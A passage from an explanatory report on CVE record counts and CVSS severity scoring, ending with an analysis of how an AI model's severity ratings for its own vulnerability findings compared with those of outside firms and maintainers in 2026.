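| Invalid, for example a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

Schloegel and colleagues found six CVE records for a single bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine. Its maintainers had never acknowledged the bug. In 14 of the ignored cases, the developers had abandoned the software years earlier or hardly anyone used it. One maintainer called such records "fuzzer fake CVEs".

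The 43% is a low estimate of the share of records that were sound, because some identifiers were only reserved and maintainers may ignore a real flaw for lack of time. A reserved identifier has been set aside without published details, so outsiders cannot judge it. Excluding reserved records raises the accepted share to 58%. The weak records were also concentrated in certain papers, since 18 of the 35 claimed only records for bugs that maintainers had fixed. Still, the audit shows that a CVE record alone is weak proof that a maintainer agreed with the finder. AI developers and security firms that advertise their CVE totals have much the same incentive as the researchers who wrote those papers.

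Some issuers publish many records on principle. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024. According to its documentation, almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might be exploitable, and this is often unclear when a developer writes the fix. The team is therefore deliberately cautious and issues records very freely for bug fixes. That helps people who want a list of every change that might matter, but a new kernel record is weaker evidence that a finding is serious than a new record from curl, whose team defines a vulnerability much more narrowly.

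Records can also appear against a maintainer's wishes. CVE-2020-19909 concerns a curl option that sets how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. If a user asked for a wait of several weeks or more, the number could overflow and curl would retry too soon. The project fixed this as an ordinary bug in 2019. In August 2023 a CVE record appeared without the curl team's involvement. The US National Vulnerability Database first scored it 9.8 out of 10, then later cut the score to 3.3. The record is still listed, tagged "disputed". In January 2024 curl became a CNA, which gives its team the first say over such claims.

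The CVE Program requires a disputed record to explain the disagreement, and its members must show the "disputed" tag wherever they display the record. A simple count still includes disputed records. The year in the identifier can also mislead, because the rules allow a CNA to use the year in which someone reserved the number. A count of identifiers that begin with "CVE-2020" would include this record, which did not become public until 2023.

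### The jump in 2026

The number of CVE records was rising quickly before AI tools found many vulnerabilities. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Growth then became much faster. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The number published per month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

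Two thirds of the rise came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. A change in how one or two of them work could therefore visibly alter the worldwide total. But about two thirds of the largest issuers published more, and the increase covered every class of vulnerability.

In 2025, 268 records credited an AI system as finder or appeared in a list published by an AI lab or vendor. Between January and October 2026, there were 2,290 such records. They made up 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records and account for only about 4% of the increase. AI may have helped find some of the others too, since only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder and many finders don't mention their tools. Lbath and colleagues treat the AI figure as a lower bound.

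Lbath and colleagues see indirect signs that AI had a larger part in the rise. Records that suppliers and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, after growing by no more than 1.3 times in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty schemes, had been growing faster than suppliers' since 2022 but now rose only 1.6 times. They suggest that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. In addition, 2.6 times as many different finders were credited as in the previous year, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51%.

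A change in reporting habits could also explain part of this pattern. A supplier that starts publishing the flaws it used to fix quietly will issue many more records without finding any more flaws. New finders may also be responding to the publicity about AI, or to easier ways of requesting a record.

The rise in reports of old, serious bugs is harder to attribute to changes in record-keeping. From July to October 2026, reports of bugs that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. This suggests that someone was finding serious errors that earlier searches had missed. The evidence is patchy, though, because outside the Linux kernel only 2% to 3% of records have a known bug age. The share of all records rated high or critical also rose, but that rise depends on who did the rating.

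The timing and breadth of the jump therefore make AI a likely cause of much of it, but nobody can yet say how much. The data don't justify crediting AI with the whole doubling or with under 3%.

The growth in CVE records has already reduced the checking they receive. NIST used to analyse every record and add details such as a list of affected products and its own severity score. In 2025 it did this for nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record, and it now gives priority to certain groups. MeriTalk (2026) reports that these include flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

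The other records still appear in the National Vulnerability Database, but are labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one, and it moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Users can ask NIST to review a particular record. Before the change, NIST normally reviewed a record eventually, but many records will now have only the issuer's account of the flaw.

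Counts by type of flaw already had problems. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to compare the type given in 15,556 records with the code and the fix. Just under half matched exactly. Most of the others were defensible, since the categories overlap, and 3.6% appeared plainly wrong. A common mistake was to record what an attacker could achieve, such as reading secret data, instead of the programming error that allowed it. A claim that a model found a certain number of memory errors is therefore hard to check from the labels alone.

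### What the records leave out

A low number of CVE records doesn't prove that a model found little. One record can cover many flaws, as happened with Firefox 150, and many fixes never get a record. Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't issue CVE identifiers for flaws their own staff find. If two companies used the same model on similar code and found the same number of flaws, one could publish hundreds of records and the other none.

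The gap in CVE records is even larger for online services. The CVE Program does not let a CNA refuse a record just because a flaw is in a cloud service, and it recommends publishing one if the flaw could do significant harm or if people outside the company need to act. But when a company repairs its own server, its customers usually have nothing to install, so the company may see no reason to announce the flaw. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw it does not intend to make public, unless someone else has disclosed it or is expected to. Software never made publicly available should not normally get a record either.

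These gaps affect Anthropic's May total of more than ten thousand findings. Some of the software the partner organisations searched may run only on their own servers or inside their offices. The public list would not contain ten thousand matching records even if every finding were real and every organisation followed the rules. An outsider therefore cannot use CVE records to confirm the total, or the lack of them to refute it.

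### What the credits can show

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, VulnCheck searched the whole CVE list for the name "Anthropic" and found it in 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as its coding assistant Claude Code, or in products that connect to them. The other 40 records credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them, and covered 28 flaws in Firefox, nine in the encryption library wolfSSL and one each in three other products.

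VulnCheck could tie only one of the 40 to Glasswing, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic says Mythos Preview found and exploited without human help. The record's credit line names a researcher "using Claude" and mentions neither Mythos nor Glasswing. VulnCheck made the connection because Anthropic had named the record in its announcement.

The search showed fairly that the public could verify very little that day, but it was a poor measure of how much the model had found, because many of the flaws were still secret while maintainers worked on patches, and CNAs fill in the credits field in different ways or leave it empty. Firefox 150 came out six days later. If VulnCheck had repeated the search then, the release would have added three records to the 40, all from the earlier batch of bugs. The three grouped records that cover Mozilla's internal finds credit its staff and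 its fuzzing team and do not mention an AI model.

Anthropic's own list also had gaps, although a developer's list should be more complete. In June, Garrity found that the company's ledger showed CVE numbers for only 14 of its fixed findings, although all of them had one, and the FreeBSD flaw was missing. In September, Garrity counted 82 CVE records in the main ledger and 70 in Anthropic's separate CVE list.

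Even a credit that names a model can cover very different work. "Using Claude" could mean that a researcher found a flaw and asked the model to explain it, or that the model searched the code on its own and the researcher only sent the report.

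## How severity scores are calculated and what they leave out

Anthropic's April and May totals counted vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, so they depended on how someone had rated each flaw. The most widely used rating system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A council that advised the US government commissioned it in 2003, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. Its main output is a base score from 0 to 10, which doesn't depend on where the software runs or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. FIRST published version 4.0 in November 2023, but many records still carry scores from the 2019 version, 3.1.

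### Eight questions and a formula

Under version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the answers and the number behind each:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
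| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low (a user's) 0.62, high (an administrator's) 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross into parts of the system under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
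| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness and service the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The answer on scope selects one of two formulas. For unchanged scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

To get the base score, the rater adds the exploitability and impact subscores, caps the sum at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

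A flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash a server without logging in has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The attacker stops the service completely but doesn't read or alter any data, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to a score of 7.5. If the attacker needs an administrator's account to cause the same crash, the privileges factor drops from 0.85 to 0.27, exploitability falls to 1.23, and the score is 4.9.

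If the attacker can also read and alter everything on the server, the impact rises to 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. That flaw scores 9.8 without a login and 7.2 with an administrator's account. Requiring that account lowers the score by 2.6 points for both the crash and the takeover, because the formula adds exploitability and impact instead of multiplying them. As a result, a takeover that requires an administrator's account scores nearly as high as a crash that anyone can cause without a login.

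The score then determines the flaw's label: critical for 9.0 to 10.0, high for 7.0 to 8.9, medium for 4.0 to 6.9, low for 0.1 to 3.9, and "none" for 0.

A count of "high or critical" flaws includes everything from 7.0 upwards, and one answer can decide whether a flaw is counted. Scope can make a large difference to the score. If the rater decides that the damage from the administrator's takeover can cross into another part of the system, the second formula applies and the score rises from 7.2 to 9.1, which is critical.

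The image library from the earlier example shows how much depends on what the rater assumes. The missing check on colours is the same in each of these cases:

| How the malicious image arrives | It only crashes the program | It lets the attacker take over |
|---|---|---|
| A website processes it automatically | 7.5, high | 9.8, critical |
| A person opens it on their own computer | 5.5, medium | 7.8, high |

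Someone whose only evidence is a crash under a sanitizer may not know which column applies. The photo site also requires an account to upload pictures, and a rater who counts a free account as a low privilege scores the crash 6.5 instead of 7.5.

### What version 4.0 changed

Raters had disagreed over several of these questions, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, split or replaced them. It also advises that an account anyone can create, like the one on the photo site, generally does not count as a privilege.

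Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get round. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally in how the software runs, such as two operations happening in a particular order. User interaction can be rated none, passive (such as viewing a page that someone has tampered with) or active (such as dismissing a security warning). Raters now judge the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the flawed system and once for any other systems the attack affects. This replaces the scope metric, and raters can include danger to people in the second judgement.

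The bands are unchanged, but scores should now carry a label showing which metrics they use. A "CVSS-B" score uses only the base metrics, while a "CVSS-BTE" score also accounts for the current threat and the environment where the software runs. NIST and most suppliers publish only CVSS-B scores.

### An unexplained formula

The answers "none", "low" and "high" are ranked by seriousness, but the ranking does not show how far apart they are. Version 3.1 assigns them the values 0, 0.22 and 0.56 and uses these in formulas that multiply and add. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that the specification does not explain these values, the constants 6.42 and 8.22, or why the formula for changed scope raises a term to the fifteenth power.

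Jonathan Spring and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected in 2018 that the CVSS formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". One of the critics, Art Manion, belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. TechTarget interviewed him about the institute's objections in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

The formula came from fitting a curve to experts' opinions. Between 2014 and 2015, members of that group described a set of real vulnerabilities using the eight metrics and sorted them into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would give each vulnerability a score in the range for its level. No equation they found fit every case, so the specification allows for a deviation of up to 0.5 points. FIRST did not publish the data others would need to repeat the exercise.

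Spring then helped test whether the result worked anyway. He and Mell took 66 of the 2,592 possible combinations of answers, which together account for 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. Twelve members of the CVSS group compared these combinations in pairs, saying which was worse and whether it was much worse. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by vote and looked for the scores closest to CVSS that agreed with the merged ranking. CVSS scores differed from those scores by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40.

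This is a good reply to the charge that the constants are arbitrary, because people can use a formula without an explanation for each number if its results match the judgements it was built to reproduce. But the test compared CVSS with the opinions of the people who maintain it, so it could not show whether those opinions were right. It also doesn't give the scores a meaning beyond their order. An 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and an average of many scores is hard to interpret. An error of 0.40 affects a count of high and critical flaws only when a score is near a boundary, but it would be enough to move the administrator's takeover, at 7.2, from high to medium.

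### Raters who disagree with each other and themselves

Even a good formula gives unreliable scores if people answer its questions inconsistently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally. They disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope even for very common types of flaw, including writing outside a block of memory, the flaw in the image library. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

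That percentage is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. The researchers planned for each person to score four flaws, so a one-in-four chance of changing any given rating would be enough to produce it. They also picked types of flaw on which experienced raters expected trouble, so people probably agree more often about a typical flaw. However, they concentrated on metrics that depend little on knowing the particular system, which makes it harder to blame the disagreement on missing information. Differences in experience, or in knowledge of the CVSS documents, explained less of the disagreement than problems with the metrics did. About 30% of the participants had never read the documents.

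Older studies that Wunder and colleagues summarise also found disagreement over severity scores. In 2015, Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to score flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of the ratings had a different severity level from the one in the National Vulnerability Database. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues gave 30 flaws to 73 students and professionals. Computer science students did worst, but the scores from security students and professionals also varied widely. The researchers left out the scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had trouble agreeing on it.

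In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. Participants also reported that about ten people usually take part in an evaluation, so colleagues may catch some of the mistakes people make when working alone. As its main safeguard, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers used to calculate it. A reader who sees a 9.8 can then check whether the rater demonstrated a takeover or assumed one.

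### One flaw with several official scores

Organisations also score the same flaw differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores that CVE record issuers gave with NIST's. Of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored, 26,931 (61%) had different scores. NIST does not always add its own score, and readers may assume that it then agrees with the issuer. Counting every flaw that only the issuer scored as an agreement lowers the share to about 37%.

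The disagreements were greatest over attack complexity, user interaction and impact. Where scores differed, suppliers and national response teams were associated with scores about 1.2 points higher relative to NIST's, and research groups with scores about 1.1 points lower. Either shift could move many flaws across the boundary at 7.0.

Zhang and colleagues discussed the causes with NIST, six issuers and seven other experts. The public description of a flaw was often too short to determine its score, so NIST's analysts assumed the worst case. Suppliers also knew things about their products that NIST did not. Some flaws allowed two attacks, an easy one that crashed the program and a difficult one that did more damage, and raters disagreed about which to score.

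Sometimes both scores were right. One Linux distributor may switch on a protection by default that another leaves off, so that the same flaw is harder to exploit in its version. A 2019 flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers, shows how the answers can vary. All the raters agreed about its scope and impact, but not about how difficult the attack was or what access it required. The scores below follow from their answers:

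| Rater | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NIST | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Two analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts disagreed about both metrics but reached the same score. The analysts said the attack needed administrator rights inside the container, a requirement none of the four organisations had recorded. The dispute doesn't affect a count of high-severity flaws, because every score falls within the high range of 7.0 to 8.9.

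A single organisation can also be inconsistent in its scoring. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's records by identical description, type of flaw and product, and in 75 of the 159 groups, the answers to the CVSS questions differed between records. The same was true of 4 of Cisco's 41 groups. Some of the variation may be justified, since issuers often write descriptions from a template and two different flaws can have the same description.

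Agreement appeared to improve after January 2025. If no response from NIST counts as agreement, the share of issuers that typically differed from NIST on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions helped, as the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But NIST was also struggling with its backlog during this period, and any score it did not check would have counted as agreement, so the drop in disagreement may partly reflect fewer checks.

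### Scores and actual attacks

Security teams often use a base score to decide which flaws are most likely to hurt them. Spring and his colleagues criticised this practice. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* makes the stronger claim that scores do not correlate with which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, and that the system cannot meaningfully measure even severity.

There are good reasons to expect at most a weak link between the base score and actual exploitation, even though the formula includes a component called "exploitability". Two of that component's four metrics barely distinguish one flaw from another. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 31,000 recent CVE records and found that 84% had low attack complexity and 73% allowed attacks over a network. The base score also doesn't reflect how many people use the software, what an attacker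 could earn or how much work a reliable exploit would take. FIRST tells raters to assume that the attacker already knows everything about the flaw.

Scores can also come too late. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which roughly half of real-world exploits appeared before anyone had published a score. Scores can be too low as well as too high. According to Wunder and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study, Fall and Kadobayashi looked at 40 flaws that had attracted heavy press coverage and found that most had lower ratings than they expected.

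The standard defence of CVSS is that it was never a forecast of attacks. FIRST's user guide (2023) says the base score measures severity, not risk. In a January 2019 mailing-list thread titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a member of Intel's security response team who signed as Bruce called the score "a single element" in a calculation of risk and said that anyone who treats it as the whole answer is "using it wrong". A weak correlation between scores and attacks does not show that the scores fail to measure severity, since attackers need only a few flaws and have reasons other than severity for choosing them.

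CVSS has optional metrics for the current threat, but in version 3.1 they have little effect on the score. If nobody has shown that an exploit is possible, the rater multiplies the score by 0.91. A score of 9.8 becomes 9.0, which is still critical. Other systems, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimate the chance of an attack directly.

The defence works for CVSS, but it also limits what a count can show. If FIRST is right about what its scores measure, a count of a thousand new flaws with high base scores shows how many could do serious damage under the raters' assumptions, but not how many anyone will attack.

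### Where the software runs

A crash gets the same base score on a hospital monitor as on a hobbyist's website, though it matters more on the monitor. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) criticised the scoring system in *Time to Change the CVSS?* for failing to account for context and danger to human life, using medical devices as an example.

According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the supplier sets the base score by assuming a reasonable worst case in an environment with no protective measures, and each user then adjusts the score to their own circumstances.

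The adjustment can be large. In version 3.1, an organisation can multiply the value for availability by 1.5 if it depends heavily on the system staying up, or by 0.5 if uptime matters little to it. For the crash that needs no login, the hospital's score would rise from 7.5 to 9.3, and the hobbyist's would fall to 5.7. CVSS is intended to allow this difference, which makes the same flaw critical for one user and medium for the other.

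This reply leaves the adjustments to the people who run the software, because only they know how they use it. NIST does not supply the adjustments, and an AI developer that publishes a total for thousands of projects cannot. Such a total can only count severity in a generic worst case. It may overstate the danger to users who have other defences and understate it for a hospital whose worst problem is a flaw with a medium score.

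### Suppliers' own scales

Many suppliers use their own scales instead of CVSS or alongside it. Microsoft and Red Hat label flaws critical, important, moderate or low, so neither has a "high" level. The lowest of Mozilla's own ratings covers the harmless crashes mentioned earlier. The curl team labels flaws low, medium, high or critical, as CVSS does, but refuses to calculate CVSS scores.

In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg describes a curl flaw that his team had rated low because it carried little risk and needed unusual circumstances. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds information to other organisations' CVE records, scored it 9.1. Stenberg asked the agency to lower the score, arguing that the people who knew the code best had already judged the flaw and that CISA had overruled them because it felt obliged to supply a number.

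The gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. The curl team lowers its rating when an attack depends on a rare situation, whereas FIRST's CVSS instructions tell raters to assume that a system has whatever configuration the attack requires. Suppose the image library checks colours properly unless a programmer turns on an option that almost nobody uses. A team using curl's approach could reasonably rate the flaw low, while a rater following the CVSS instructions could give it 9.8.

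Each organisation also uses its severity scale for its own purposes. A supplier may use its labels to decide how quickly to release a fix, and it bases them on what it knows about its own product. A "high" from a browser maker and a "high" from a maintainer of an image library may therefore have little in common, and a total that combines them is hard to interpret. The May total in Project Glasswing combined flaws from about fifty organisations' software, so its "high or critical" has a single meaning only if someone rated all of the flaws on the same scale.

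### Language models as scorers

Scoring thousands of flaws by hand is slow, and researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models the descriptions from their 31,000 CVE records, along with two worked examples, and asked for the eight CVSS answers. They took the published answers as correct. GPT-5 did best overall, with an average accuracy of 79%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 57%. The results for each metric, in per cent, were uneven:

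| Metric | Always guessing the most common answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84 | 85 |
| Attack vector | 73 | 88 |
| Privileges required | 50 | 72 |
| User interaction | 63 | 89 |
| Scope | 68 | 77 |
| Confidentiality | 45 | 76 |
| Integrity | 37 | 78 |
| Availability | 40 | 68 |

GPT-5 had the most trouble with availability and privileges, and it gained almost nothing on attack complexity. For privileges, the models often confused "none" with "low". For the crash that anyone on the internet can cause, that mistake alone would lower the score from 7.5 to 6.5, and the rating from high to medium. Mistaking the total loss of service for a partial one would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.3.

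An average accuracy of 79% also makes the scores look more reliable than they are, because each score depends on all eight answers. If mistakes on the eight metrics were independent, GPT-5 would have got every answer right for only about 15% of the flaws. The true share is likely to be higher, because mistakes probably cluster in the harder cases. Some wrong answers also leave the severity label unchanged.

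The models tended to misjudge the same vulnerabilities. For 28.7% of the records, all six gave the wrong answer on availability, and combining their answers raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that leave out essential details. That is plausible, but part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its mistakes, and longer descriptions did not improve results.

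Some of a model's apparent errors may also come from the published answers it is marked against. Issuers often disagree with NIST, so a model could lose marks for a defensible answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller language model trained to predict CVSS answers was much less accurate on certain issuers' records. For one issuer, its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40%. Such a model may be learning one organisation's habits instead of how to judge severity.

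Scoring from code alone was harder, at least for small models. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, some of whom work at Cisco, wanted models that companies could run on their own machines without sending code to anyone else. They gave the models fragments of vulnerable C and C++ code no longer than 300 characters. The most reliable of the small models, CodeLlama2-7B, had a mean squared error of about 7 even with three examples in the prompt. That is a typical error of about 2.6 points, which is more than the width of the "high" band. GPT-4o-mini, which runs in the cloud, did substantially better.

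These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are several generations newer and can read an entire program. Leaked answers are still a problem when testing newer models. When Jafarikhah and colleagues included the CVE identifier in a trial on 1,000 records, accuracy jumped because the models could recall the published score. They left the identifiers out of the main test, but a model may still recognise a well-known flaw from its description. Newer models have more published scores in their training data, so a fair test needs flaws disclosed after their training ended.

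*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, found that such care was uncommon. It concluded that accuracy reported for one period did not reliably carry over to another. Only six of the studies reported their results clearly enough to earn full marks for reproducibility, and none tested whether a model's explanations helped human analysts. In one study, a model's judgement of a flaw shifted with the other reports in the same batch, which is a concern for anyone who has a model rate thousands of findings at once. Ullah and colleagues recommend using models to gather evidence for analysts rather than to decide scores on their own.

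All the tests with CVE descriptions also made rating easier for the models, because somebody had already confirmed the flaw and described its effects. A model that rates its own new finding has to work out those facts itself.

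## How severity ratings by AI systems held up on review

Most of the "thousands" in the April announcement had only Claude's own severity label, so the total depends on how well the model judges severity. Anthropic records that label before any outsider reviews the finding, so the label can be compared with later ratings from security firms and maintainers.

Five such comparisons appeared in 2026. Carlini and colleagues published the first in April, and Anthropic published others in May and November. In early September, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers. The security company Echo made a similar comparison for a smaller set of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

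| Comparison | Who judged | Which findings | What agreement meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Contractors | 198 reports | Same label out of four | 89% |
| Anthropic, May | Six outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | Real, and still high or critical | 62.4% |
| VulnCheck, September | Maintainers | Those on Anthropic's public ledger with both ratings | Similar shares rated high or critical | Claude 91.5%, maintainers 51.3% |
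| Echo | Maintainers and independent CVSS scorers | 27 with CVE records | Same label out of four | 13 of 27 |
| Anthropic, November | Outside firms | 1,868 on the ledger | Same label out of four | 88.0% |

Echo sells software supply chain security, and VulnCheck sells data that help customers decide which flaws to fix first. Both companies benefit if people distrust an AI developer's severity labels. Anthropic engaged the outside reviewers in the other three comparisons, and it benefits if people trust the labels.

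### Putting the results on one scale

Anthropic used a looser test of agreement with Claude's severity ratings in May than in April. It asked only whether a finding was real and still belonged in the top two levels, so changing "critical" to "high" no longer counted as disagreement, as it had when a contractor did so in April. Claude still did worse in May. Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings as false alarms. Of the 1,587 they accepted as real, they kept 1,094 (68.9%) in the top two levels and moved the other 493 down.

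Garrity compared overall shares, so his figures don't show what happened to each finding. They do show that maintainers kept at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. That maximum assumes Claude had also given a high or critical rating to every finding that maintainers placed in those levels.

Echo's figures set a similar upper limit on the share of high and critical ratings that held up. Claude rated eight of the 27 flaws critical, 15 high and four medium. The reviewers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low, so at most 17 of the 23 flaws that Claude rated high or critical (74%) stayed in those two categories. The reviewers confirmed only one of the eight critical ratings. Claude overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated that of one, in jq, a command-line tool for processing data.

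These two results are probably not independent. In June, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings on Anthropic's ledger, all with CVE records. Echo's 27 are probably the same flaws, which would make them part of the larger set Garrity examined in September.

### Where the downgraded findings went

For the November comparison, Anthropic published the full grid of ratings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
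|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's 88% is well above the 65% it would have scored by rating every finding "high". But its critical ratings were much less reliable than the rest. The firms agreed with only 170 of 302. Across all severity levels, they lowered 169 ratings and raised 56.

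These errors barely change the combined count of high and critical flaws, but they inflate the count of critical flaws by 60%. Claude rated 1,430 of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 1,411 that way. The totals are close because the firms moved nearly as many findings into those two levels as out of them. Claude rated 302 findings critical, compared with the firms' 189.

The firms left 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings at high or critical, compared with 69% of the real findings in May. Better rating by newer models may explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it, because reviewers had moved 493 real findings out of the top two levels by May, and the November grid contains only 57 such cases. Unless reviewers later reversed hundreds of their decisions, most of the downgraded findings are missing from the grid.

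Anthropic's reporting rules probably explain why. The grid covers only findings on the ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report. In May, Anthropic said its human-reviewed reports were limited to high and critical flaws, and it still prioritizes those. A finding that a firm had lowered to medium was therefore less likely to reach the ledger. The 88% agreement rate is for findings selected partly by the firms' own ratings, and these make up fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that firms have confirmed as real.

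The filter may not be the only cause. Of the 402 findings in the grid that firms rated medium, Claude had rated only 31 higher. If Claude still overstated severity as often as in May, more downgraded findings should have appeared once Anthropic began reporting more medium flaws.

The choice of findings for review also affects which errors come to light. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates, or about 27%, high or critical. Reviewers concentrated on that group, and a critical rating can only stay the same or fall. Findings that Claude rated too low are easier to miss. In the November grid, firms raised 38 of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low to high or critical, so a total based on Claude's high and critical labels would omit them.

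### Other possible reasons for the gap

The April contractors may have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, which could have influenced their choice. Anthropic's descriptions of the process do not make clear whether reviewers see Claude's rating. If reviewers did see it in May, they still moved nearly a third of the real findings out of the top two severity levels.

Different judges may also apply different standards. Anthropic says that maintainers often have severity rules specific to their project, which Claude does not have access to while it works. It says the outside firms take these rules into account and so tend to give lower ratings than Claude. This would also help explain why Claude agreed least with the maintainers, who know their own rules best.

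Garrity notes that Anthropic's ledger lists the severity labels without the CVSS metric values behind them, so readers cannot tell whether Claude misjudged the access an attacker needs, the damage or something else. The model, the firm and the maintainer may also have used different scoring systems. Garrity suspects that Claude rated severity from a generic instruction and that a prompt written by a specialist would produce better ratings. If so, part of the gap comes from the harness rather than a limit of the model.

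These explanations remain hypotheses. The April result is the hardest to interpret because Carlini and colleagues sent the highest-severity bugs to the contractors but did not publish a grid like the one from November.

### Two critical ratings that fell

Temporal Server runs long business processes, called workflows, such as taking an order from payment to delivery. One installation can serve several teams or customers, each with its own compartment, called a namespace. Claude Mythos Preview found a way for a user of one namespace to interfere with workflows in another. A request to change a batch of workflows included an ID and a name for the namespace. The server checked the ID but acted on the name, so an attacker could supply the ID of their own namespace with the name of a victim's. The component that carried out the request could have administrator rights over every namespace.

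Claude rated the flaw critical. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the public card for the finding, lists no rating from a security firm and notes that the model had found the flaw by analysing the code, without yet reproducing it in a running system. Temporal gave it a CVSS score of 2.3, which is low. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* lists the conditions for an attack:

- The attacker needs an account with write access to a namespace in the same cluster.
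- They must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows.
- The server's internal components must have authority across namespaces, which depends on how the operator has set it up.

Help Net Security reports that the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential, which makes the attack sound harder than it does in Temporal's description. Temporal says that the server's own worker holds that credential and that the flaw lets an ordinary user with write access misuse it.

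The second case involves MinIO, a system that stores files for other programs, often across several machines. When one machine asked another for a file, it could add "../" steps to the path to reach files outside the storage area. Claude rated the flaw critical, the outside firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium, according to a copy of Anthropic's card on Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability records.

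The attack needs a token signed with the root password for the whole cluster, and it does not work on single-machine installations. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42600* gives the flaw a base score of 4.9, the same score as a crash that requires an administrator's account. If the attack did not need that token, the score would be 7.5, which is high.

Even then it would not be critical, because a flaw that only lets an attacker read data cannot score above 8.6 under CVSS 3.1. Claude's rating may have accounted for further damage the stolen files would help the attacker do, or it may not have been based on CVSS.

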